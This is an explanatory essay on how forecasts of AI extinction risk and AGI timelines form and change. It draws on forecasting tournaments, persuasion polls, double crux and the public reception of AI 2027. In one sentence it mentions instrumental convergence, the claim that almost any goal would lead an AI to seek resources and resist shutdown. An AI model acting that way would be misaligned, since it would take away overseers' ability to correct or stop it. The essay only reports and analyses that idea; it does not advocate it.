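All 11 sceptics came from that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and offered them money for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

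The format may partly explain why opinions moved so little. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complex topic. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But these problems can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also hardly moved in the 2023 project, which had calls, moderators and hourly pay.

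The low probabilities also call for some caution. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An institute employee thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, but a commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect would matter a great deal.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

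| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results would together favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but a single underestimate of language models could explain all four, so the real figure is much lower.

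Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Participants who forecast the short term well were as worried about the long term as those who forecast it badly.

That comparison uses the risk estimates people gave in 2022, so it can't show whether anyone revised them afterwards. If superforecasters gave AI a low chance of causing extinction because they expected slow progress, these results gave them reason to raise their estimates. But in the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% in the worried group. Expecting slow progress on benchmarks was therefore probably not load-bearing for the sceptics' low estimates. It may have mattered more to their timing,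 since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts roughly every month. If the institute asks the same people about long-run risk before and after surprising results, their answers could show directly whether those beliefs follow the evidence. The tournament's next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

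### Showing arguments to the public

Most people outside these studies have never spent 80 hours on AI risk, so they might be easier to persuade. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four small polls of about 570 Americans for the research group AI Impacts. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

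The main poll had 500 people and used ten arguments for AI risk. About 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 17.

An eleventh argument, included as a decoy, was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but third from first for being compelling. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero. Calling an argument compelling is therefore poor evidence that a person's belief depends on it.

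The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable species did less well. The appeal to expert opinion came last, although people often rely on it in public. One reader suggested that this was because the text implied that experts put the risk at about 5%. Poll respondents started at 24% on average, so learning the experts' figure should have lowered many people's estimates.

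Small details of the polls had large effects. In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. A shift of one or two points is therefore weak evidence about the arguments themselves.

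### Readings for experts and a talk at Harvard

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried something similar with 111 AI experts, mostly academics. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" describes a vivid near-term scenario. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, and their views shifted only slightly.

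With about 28 people per reading, Field could easily have missed a modest effect. He also found that the experts' opinions clustered. People who thought AIs would remain tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. Others tended to reject all three views. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety. Among all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources and resist shutdown.

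A live event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

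| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This wasn't a randomized experiment, and it had no control group that answered both surveys without hearing the talk. The audience had chosen to come, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker even though their answers were anonymous. In the experts' row, two people changed their answers. Still, the difference between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments well is large, and pressure to agree doesn't obviously explain it.

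None of these studies isolates the effect of a single step in an argument, but the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) could be adapted to do so. Participants state their views, read a briefing about AI risks, and state their views again. Some read a version that describes the AI in human terms, and others read one that doesn't. A researcher could instead keep the wording the same and leave out one premise at a time. If readers were just as worried without a premise as with it, that premise did little to persuade them.

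### Why so few people moved

People may have kept their views because they had already heard the arguments. Someone who has counted an argument once shouldn't count it again, and the Harvard results fit this. But before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were about as worried as people who knew little about them. If hearing the arguments adds 12 points and the effect lasts, those who knew them well should have started out more worried. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are already unusually worried.

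This explanation doesn't fit Field's experts well, since many didn't know the basic concepts and a warning still hardly changed their views. It fits the 2023 project better, because the sceptics had all taken part in the tournament the year before. But it doesn't explain why the arguments hadn't persuaded them the first time.

The arguments may also not have been load-bearing. The sceptics more or less said so, since they put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The evidence that this is true of the worried group is much weaker. These studies measure whether adding an argument changes beliefs, whereas the removal test takes one away. An argument that persuades no listeners can still be what the speaker's own belief depends on. The worried participants heard weeks of objections, but if they thought the objections failed,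 they still had all their arguments.

Conditional forecasts come closer to the removal test, because people estimate how much their beliefs would change if a particular thing turned out to be true. These are still predictions about one's own mind, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to distrust them. In 2030, the institute can check whether people have changed their minds as much as they predicted.

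One highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because trusted peers changing their minds would signal important new evidence, and only partly because people conform. Either way, part of each person's belief seems to depend on what their peers think, and an argument about AI affects that part only if it persuades the peers too.

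Differences in worldview explain more of the disagreement in the institute's studies. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and pandemics. A general sense of how fragile the world is could explain that pattern, but an argument about AI alignment can't.

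The two groups were also much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. On 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, concluded that both groups are concerned but disagree strongly about timing. Timing is probably part of the explanation, but the groups may also be closer because the thousand-year question counts outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe.

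Researchers can also use "worldview" as a name for whatever they failed to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the best questions, and they tested cruxes only one at a time. If ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. Most of the questions were weaker than that, and many probably overlapped, but short-term evidence could still matter more than the 5% figure suggests. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that asking everyone the same list of questions works poorly when people divide up the world differently. It suggests that each person take the other's model and fill in her own probabilities.

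In an abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They say the tournament's results would make sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. But someone who sincerely expects danger only from much more powerful AI would make the same forecasts. People with unusual opinions also tend to overestimate how many others share them, so this is weak evidence about how the worried participants reached their views.

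If the sceptics' estimates are low mainly because they believe the world changes slowly, evidence can still count against those estimates, even if no single question answered by 2030 would settle the disagreement. The tournament has already produced some evidence on both sides. AI improved faster than either group expected, while green hydrogen stayed more expensive and machines captured far less carbon dioxide from the air than either group forecast. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI changes quickly but most other things don't, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

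## How a reader can tell the two kinds apart

Readers can't run the removal test on an author, but authors leave plenty of evidence about their reasons in old forecasts, interviews, model settings and bets. Any one piece can mislead, so several are worth checking.

### Asking the author

If a reader asks someone which argument their view depends on, the first answer may not be much use. Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) describes people who heard his ideas about superintelligence and said they had no reason to believe him because he didn't have a PhD. He suspected that most of them had instantly rejected the ideas for sounding like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had thought of the PhD afterwards. They didn't raise it when he wrote about human rationality, though he had no PhD then either. He expected that if he got one, they would say he needed tenure.

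Yudkowsky thinks this happened to Eric Drexler, whose critics wanted technical details of his nanotechnology, or a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and got a PhD for them, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them may have read the details and found them unconvincing, in which case the lack of details had been a real objection.

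Yudkowsky uses a person's "true reason" to mean whatever was decisive when they first rejected the idea. The removal test concerns what keeps the belief in place today, so "What would you believe if this argument turned out to be wrong?" is a better question than "Why do you think that?" It helps to ask for a number. If an author who puts the risk at 40% says she would drop to 35%, the argument is mostly illustrative, and if she says 10%, it is load-bearing. One commenter on the essay objected that there needn't be a single true objection, so it is also worth asking about arguments in pairs.

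Yudkowsky warns that psychoanalyzing an opponent in public tends to wreck the conversation. He suggests asking the other person whether their stated reason is the real one or comes from some intuition or professional habit, and leaving them to consider the more embarrassing possibilities privately.

Authors can be wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. Once somebody has refuted an argument, its author also has a motive to say that it never mattered, so answers from before the refutation are more reliable. A reader who can't reach the author can look for earlier answers in interviews, such as the one in which Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 timelines supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning. The reader can also check whether the author applies the argument consistently. Someone who dismisses short timelines because "nobody can predict technology",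 but confidently predicts slow progress, probably has another reason for dismissing them.

### Comparing dates

An argument can't have produced a belief that the author held before the argument existed. Readers can often check which came first from dated posts, podcasts and forecasts on prediction sites. This check was enough to show that the best-known AI 2027 model didn't produce the scenario's date.

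An argument can become the main support for a belief that something else first produced, or make a weak belief much stronger. An author who gave AI catastrophe a 20% chance in 2020 and a 60% chance after working out a new argument in 2023 was already worried, but her odds have risen sixfold since. A reader who checks only whether she was worried in 2020 will miss this. Publication dates can also mislead, because an author may have thought of the argument years before writing it up.

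If the argument came before the author's belief, that proves little about whether the argument is load-bearing, because anything else that happened earlier could also have caused the belief.

### Checking the model against its author

When an author publishes both a model output and an all-things-considered view, the difference between them comes from something outside the model. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland moved the model's median date for an automated coder about a year and a half later, and moved the date for 90% confidence from 2062 to 2085. A reader who compared only the medians would have missed most of his doubt about the model.

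Kokotajlo wrote in the same update that his intuition favored an earlier date, but that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. His median could also match the model's because he had adjusted its settings, as with Cotra's in 2020, but his remark that his intuition differed from the model's result makes that less likely.

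A gap between an author's forecast and her model's output doesn't show that she gives the model little weight, either. If she always adds two years to the output because she thinks models are too optimistic, her forecast will never match the output but will change whenever the output changes.

Readers can also change the settings if the author has put the model online. Kokotajlo reported that replacing his accelerating trend in time horizons with a steady exponential moved his date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent AIs as well gave 2030. All of these settings were plausible at the time. When plausible settings produce such different dates, the author's reason for believing any one of them must lie partly in the choice of settings, not only in the model's equations.

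That doesn't make the model a sham, because she may have chosen each setting on its merits. It helps if she did so without seeing the results, as Lifland and colleagues tried to do in August 2026. Readers usually have to take the author's word for this, but they can look for a record of the settings dated before the author ran the model. They can also compare versions of the model. Suppose new data on AI progress makes the forecast date three years earlier, and in the same revision the author raises the bar for what counts as AGI, which makes it three years later. That could be a coincidence, but if it happens in two or three revisions in a row, the author is probably making changes to keep the date the same.

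### Watching what happens after a refutation

A reader can best tell whether an argument was load-bearing or illustrative when it is publicly refuted. If the author publishes forecasts regularly, the reader can compare the last forecast before the refutation with the first one after it. An unchanged forecast suggests that the argument was illustrative, but only if the author accepts the refutation. The reader should therefore first check whether the author has published a correction, a retraction or a new version of the model.

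People can also be late to change their beliefs, as Mowshowitz thought many were after METR's report on Anthropic. The date of a change shows when someone reconsidered, but the cause may be older.

### Labels, confidence and named cruxes

Some authors say which kind of argument they are making. When Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of automated AI research in 2027, they wrote at the top that the modelling might contain errors but that these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. A critic who wants to change their minds should therefore address METR's report, which they named as their biggest influence, instead of looking for bugs in the code. The statement could be overconfident, but they made it before any criticism, so it was not an excuse made up in response.

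A label is much weaker evidence if it first appears after a refutation, and archived copies of a web page often show when an author added it. Some labels are also too inconspicuous for the claim they qualify. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading AI 2027 as a fast scenario rather than a typical one, but it did so in a blog post, where readers were less likely to see it than the year in the title.

An author's stated confidence is another clue. Suppose an essay argues for its conclusion from four independent premises, and its author gives each premise an 80% chance of being true but says she is 85% sure of the conclusion. The chance that all four premises are true is only 41%, so much of her confidence comes from something that isn't in the essay. Either she has other arguments for the conclusion or she was sure of it anyway.

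A reader can learn very little from the length of a list of reasons. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of a handbook on reasoning, Sabien points out that a person who wants to win may hide the reason that matters among eleven supporting points, hoping opponents will waste their time on the others.

### Bets, grants and careers

Actions show whether someone believes a conclusion, but they are poor evidence of why. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, mentions a bet with Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research, a question that was a crux only for Lewis. He expected that losing would change his mind substantially, but thought that Shulman, if he lost, might still view MIRI favourably because of other evidence.

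A bet is better evidence of someone's confidence in an argument when its terms are specific to that argument. A forecaster who bets that METR's time horizons will keep doubling every four months is at least confident in the trend her model uses, whereas she could bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 for any reason. The absence of bets is weak evidence in this field, because someone who bet on human extinction could not collect if it happened.

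Grants and careers have the same weakness as evidence, because one decision can make sense under many beliefs. A researcher who says AGI is four years away and then starts a six-year degree may not believe her own forecast, or the degree may be her best option either way. If she had turned down the degree because of a model, then applied again the month after somebody found an error in the model, that would be better evidence that her decision depended on it. Readers can sometimes find such changes in grant write-ups and in posts explaining why someone left a job.

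### Double crux

A reader can use a more thorough method if the author is willing to talk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a procedure called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. In CFAR's example, one person thinks schools should require uniforms because uniforms hide class differences. If the other opposes uniforms because he thinks they don't, the two can stop arguing about uniforms and find out whether uniforms hide class differences.

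The procedure has five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 15% that AGI will arrive by 2032.
2. Make it concrete, by defining the terms and choosing specific cases. Many disagreements disappear here, because the two people meant different things by "AGI".
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists what would change their mind, preferably before hearing the other's list, and then they compare.
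4. Check the candidate by imagining that the answer is in. Suppose they settle on whether AI agents will be completing three-month software projects by the end of 2027. The sceptic pictures it happening and notices that he would still be at 20%, so this isn't a crux for him.
5. Repeat with another candidate, or with the reasons behind the one they found.

The fourth step is the removal test, which the person who holds the belief applies to himself. He may still get it wrong. Sabien notes that two people can settle the second claim definitively, and one of them can then discover that his view of the original question hasn't changed. Though disappointing for them, this shows that the claim wasn't load-bearing for him, even if he had thought it was.

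There is little evidence that the procedure works. The handbook says it "has yet to receive formal study", and CFAR calls its own method of searching for cruxes the weakest part. In an informal trial at one workshop, instructors taught double crux to half the participants and discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong. The double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But instructors had told only that group to turn its disagreements into concrete predictions, and this alone may explain the difference.

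Lewis thinks double cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people disagree, because most beliefs about such questions rest on many considerations of moderate strength. If two people each have a single crux in 30% of their disagreements, independently of each other, both will have one only 9% of the time, and even then their cruxes may differ. He prefers a method he has seen good philosophers use, in which each person offers the considerations that influence them most, and they discuss these in order of how much their confidence depends on each, without expecting any one to settle the matter.

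A CFAR instructor replied that a belief with many supports can still have one crux. He has many reasons to think that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and his own school experiments, but all of them would become irrelevant if he learned he was standing on the moon. Something similar may be true of AI. A person could have a dozen reasons to expect slow change, and all of them might assume that people will keep doing the research.

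The evidence so far on AI risk favours Lewis. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants looked for cruxes for eight weeks, and the best ones they found would each have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between them. CFAR does allow for people who have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Such a person would keep the belief after losing any three of the eight, but not after losing a fourth. For a reader who wants to know what someone's belief depends on, Lewis's ranked list is more useful than a search for one shared crux, because the list also works when no such crux exists.

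### One forecaster, several explanations

Suppose a forecaster named Ruth publishes a model that puts AGI at the start of 2028, while her own median forecast is mid-2029. A critic finds an error in the model. Ruth accepts the correction, which moves the model's date to the start of 2032, and a month later she publishes a new median forecast, the start of 2030.

The model's estimate moved by 48 months and Ruth's by 6, or one eighth as much. If hers had moved by the full 48 months, it would now be the middle of 2033. At least three different histories would produce the same ratio, so it doesn't by itself show that the model hardly mattered to her.

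| What happened | Effect of the correction alone | What a reader could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth averages the model with other evidence that points to about September 2029, and gives the model one eighth of the weight | 6 months later | Further corrections to the model also move her by an eighth |
| Ruth gives the model half the weight, but an impressive new AI came out that month and moved her 18 months earlier | 24 months later | Forecasters who never used the model moved earlier that month |
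| Ruth has three estimates and takes the middle one: the model's, the middle of 2029 from revenue, and the start of 2030 from her view of current AIs | 6 months later | A second failure moves her much further |

In the second history, the model was four times as important to Ruth as the pass-through figure suggests. News can also make the model look more important than it was. If Ruth had ignored the model and a delayed data center had moved her forecast six months later, a reader would still calculate a pass-through of one eighth.

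The best remedy is a comparison group. If forecasters with similar views who didn't use Ruth's model moved their forecasts 18 months earlier while she moved hers 6 months later, the correction probably pushed her forecast back by about 24 months, or half the change in the model. This works only if the others saw the same news and would have reacted to it as she did. When no such group exists, a reader can look for an author who separates the causes. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, saying that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

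The third history is harder to detect. Ruth's forecast is the middle of three estimates, which were originally 2028, mid-2029 and 2030. The correction moved the model's estimate from 2028 to 2032, so her forecast moved from mid-2029 to 2030. If the revenue estimate then fails too and moves from mid-2029 to 2033, her forecast becomes 2032. Either failure alone would delay her forecast by six months, but both together would delay it by two and a half years.

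The other tests can narrow this down. Suppose Ruth said on a podcast two years before she built the model that she expected AGI around 2030. Then the model didn't produce her belief, though it might still support it. The model's median was 18 months earlier than hers before the correction and two years later than hers after it, while her own median barely changed. Changing the shape of one growth curve in her spreadsheet gives anything from 2027 to 2041, and she has no record of when she chose the shape she used. Her report calls the model "the basis of our forecast". Her public bet on the model's main trend shows that she trusts the trend, but it gives no information about the date.

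The evidence so far fits two explanations about equally well. Ruth may give the model little weight, or her belief may have enough other support to stand without it. A reader who writes to her can tell which by asking what she would believe without both the model and the revenue estimate. If she says the start of 2030, neither matters much. If she says 2032 or later, the two are load-bearing together, although neither is alone, and "the basis of our forecast" was exaggerated but partly true.

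### What authors can do

Ruth could have saved everyone this work with a few sentences in her report. The most useful thing an author can do is rank her reasons and put a number beside each, as in "Without the model, my median would be 2030, and without the revenue trend as well, it would be 2032." Muehlhauser already asks authors to say which considerations matter most. With numbers, readers can also see how much more the top reason matters than the next, and whether any of the reasons overlap.

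An author who got her number from someone else should say so. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the suspicion that everyone is treating everyone else's timelines as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people. In one of its sample wordings, the speaker says they put their own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, got 2030, and don't know whether they accept its assumptions. A reader learns from that one sentence that refuting the assumptions might change the speaker's mind, but that the speaker can't defend them.

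Authors can also say in advance what would change their number. In the AI Futures Project's update at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo listed what he would watch for. If AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would take that as evidence for shorter timelines, and if it doubled or did worse, as evidence for longer ones. Benchmark trends that kept their pace or sped up would also shorten his timelines. About three months later he moved his dates earlier, partly because time horizons had grown faster. Readers could see that he had named this kind of evidence before he knew whether it would support shorter or longer timelines.

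But he gave directions without amounts, so nobody could check whether he had moved far enough. One defender of double crux was more specific when Lewis criticized the technique. He said he would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it if the figure was only 10% to 25%. A forecaster could do the same by writing, "If revenue only doubles this year, I will move my median at least two years later." If revenue does only double and she finds she doesn't want to move her median, she should publish that too, because it means her forecast depended on something she hadn't listed.

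## What confusing the two does to debates, forecasts and policy

Few readers look up an author's old podcasts and forecasts before responding to her argument, so they often misjudge how much her belief depends on it. They may mistake an illustration for the basis of her belief, or dismiss the basis as an illustration.

Mistaking either kind of argument for the other can lead to a large error. The forecaster in the first table should drop from 69% to 67% if she loses her weakest argument, and to 35% if she loses her strongest. A reader who mistakes her weakest argument for her strongest will call her stubborn when she barely moves. If a critic refutes her strongest argument and she claims it was only an example, the reader may accept her staying at 69%.

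### How debates go wrong

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus quotes his original response to the scenario, which gave a very small chance that the future would go exactly as described and a "vastly higher probability" that it wouldn't. He was right, but the same is true of any month-by-month story, and the authors had never claimed otherwise. A critic who shows that such a story won't come true in detail has refuted something its authors don't believe. If he then waits for them to change their minds, he will conclude that they don't respond to evidence, while they will think he hasn't read their work.

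Marcus also called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". That is fair to the story, but not to the timelines model published with it. Dismissing both as fiction doesn't identify any errors to correct. titotal looked for errors in the model, and the corrections helped to change Lifland's forecast.

Authors can also use this mistake to avoid lowering their estimates. Suppose someone starts at 20% and has three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, which take her to 94%. Critics refute one argument a year. She should drop to 80%, then 50%, then 20%. But each year she could say that the refuted argument was only an illustration and stay at 94%. She would sound reasonable every time, because people with overdetermined beliefs honestly say the same thing. Only someone who had kept count for all three years would notice that all her arguments had been refuted.

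### Ten forecasts from two sources

Not knowing where a number came from does the most damage when many people repeat it. Suppose each independent forecast of the year AGI will arrive has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 years. Averaging cancels out some of the error, so the average of ten forecasts has a typical error of 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2 years. But if ten people are repeating two original forecasts, the typical error of their average is at best 10 ÷ √2, or about 7.1 years.

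| What the reader hears | Typical error of the average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent forecasts | 3.2 years | ±6 years |
| Two forecasts, each from five people | 7.1 years | ±14 years |
| Two forecasts, one from nine people and one from a single person | 9.1 years | ±18 years |

If ten people's forecast dates for AGI average 2045, a reader who thinks the dates are independent will be 95% sure that AGI will arrive between 2039 and 2051. If five of those people are repeating one source and the other five are repeating another, her 95% range should be 2031 to 2059.

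Double counting is even worse for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2032, and each independent expert who expects it by then doubles the odds she gives it. Ten such experts would raise her estimate to 99.6%, but two would raise it only to 50%.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warns that people who count this way will hold their forecasts too firmly, because they think they have more evidence than they do. They may also come to believe that the community has largely settled the question of timelines. Groups who mostly talk to each other may converge on similar dates for no good reason.

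People can converge without anybody being careless. In an information cascade, people give so much weight to what others have already said that their own evidence barely affects what they say. Suppose one forecaster's evidence points to 2030 and another's to 2040. They talk, and both start saying 2035. Eight more people join one at a time, each with evidence pointing to 2050. Each newcomer reports the average of her own date and the dates the others now give. The first newcomer says 2040, and so do the other seven. An outsider who asks all ten hears no date later than 2040, although the dates their own evidence points to average 2047.

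In this example the cascade makes the dates earlier, but it can also make them later. Kokotajlo once polled readers of one of his posts on both their personal impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the personal impressions gave notably earlier dates. He took this as weak evidence that deference was making timelines longer on average, at least in his community, where Cotra's forecast in the 2050s was still a common reference point. The poll was informal, and the people who read and answered him may not have been typical. In 2024, by contrast, Lifland's median became earlier, partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

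The simplest remedy is for forecasters to publish both numbers, so that readers can combine the personal impressions themselves. For this reason, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum usually states probabilities close to his non-deferring view. He admits he can't fully separate the two, because he formed his own view by talking to many people.

Press lists of famous people's estimates make the problem harder to see. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports probabilities of doom of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The last three roughly agree, but this may not be independent confirmation, because each man may well have heard the others' figures. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is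 "really just making a wild guess".

### What Vance took from AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of AI 2027 in the US government. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) presented the scenario under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat interviewed Vance later that month, and *AI #117*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes the exchange at length. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

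He didn't name the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) states that he read it, while a Guardian story, republished by the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, only has him "appear" to refer to it. Axios is almost certainly right, given whom Douthat had just interviewed.

But Vance doesn't seem to have adopted the scenario's date. In the same interview he predicted "a relatively slow pace of change" in jobs, far slower than the pace in AI 2027, with truck drivers getting more sleep and higher wages. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about a world that might "very soon" have no cybersecurity. He mentioned the paper just after describing the cybersecurity threat, so it may have contributed to that fear, though he didn't say so.

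Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* blames the scenario for reactions like this, arguing that its thriller plot about an arms race overwhelms its message about safety. If so, Vance remembered the story's setting better than its main claim. But American politicians had worried about China's AI long before the scenario came out, so he would probably have given the same answer without it.

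### Forecasts in Congress

Members of Congress have heard forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive from AI companies as well as from scenario writers. At a House hearing in June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, a member asked Clark about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he answered that powerful AI was coming soon, so blocking state laws without a federal framework would leave a vacuum. The date mattered to this argument because a few years without rules would be less dangerous if powerful AI were decades away.

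*Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, quotes three company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current presidential term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said three to five years. Clark, the other witness, works for Amodei and used Amodei's image of a country of geniuses, so a member who heard both witnesses would have heard Anthropic's forecast twice. The three company heads' forecasts aren't fully independent either, because they follow much of the same research and all benefit if investors think AGI is near.

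Illustrations also appear in congressional hearings. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened the June hearing by playing what he introduced as a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress," he said. He then described his planned AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The clip was clearly an illustration rather than evidence, and the bill as he described it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

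Other members have relied on predictions about jobs. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the House speaker for hearings, citing layoffs that had already happened and AI company heads' predictions of the worst unemployment since the Great Depression. In *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from his office, Rep. Dave Min warns that his constituents will feel the effects "very soon" and fears "a revolution on our hands". None of these statements mentions AI 2027. Its documented influence in Washington is limited to Vance having read it, which is much less than its fame suggests.

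### How a later date became a retraction

By the end of 2025 the AI 2027 authors had moved their forecasts later, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The Guardian's story began by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, it gave readers the information they needed to correct that opening. It reported that 2027 had been only the team's "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a later date, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

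Inc.'s article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), as reposted on a blog, begins by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and AIs kill nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said that the new forecast, unlike the original scenario, didn't try to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity, but the original hadn't really predicted that either. These writers mistook one ending of a story for a forecast, and so read its absence from a forecasting model as a change of mind.

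Apart from the mix-up between most likely years and medians, the AI Futures Project complained that some articles implied it had once been confident in the 2027 date. It also complained that several articles attributed the default date on its website to Kokotajlo. That date was based on the settings of Lifland, whose median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The Guardian gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, seven years after the scenario's date, whereas Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years.

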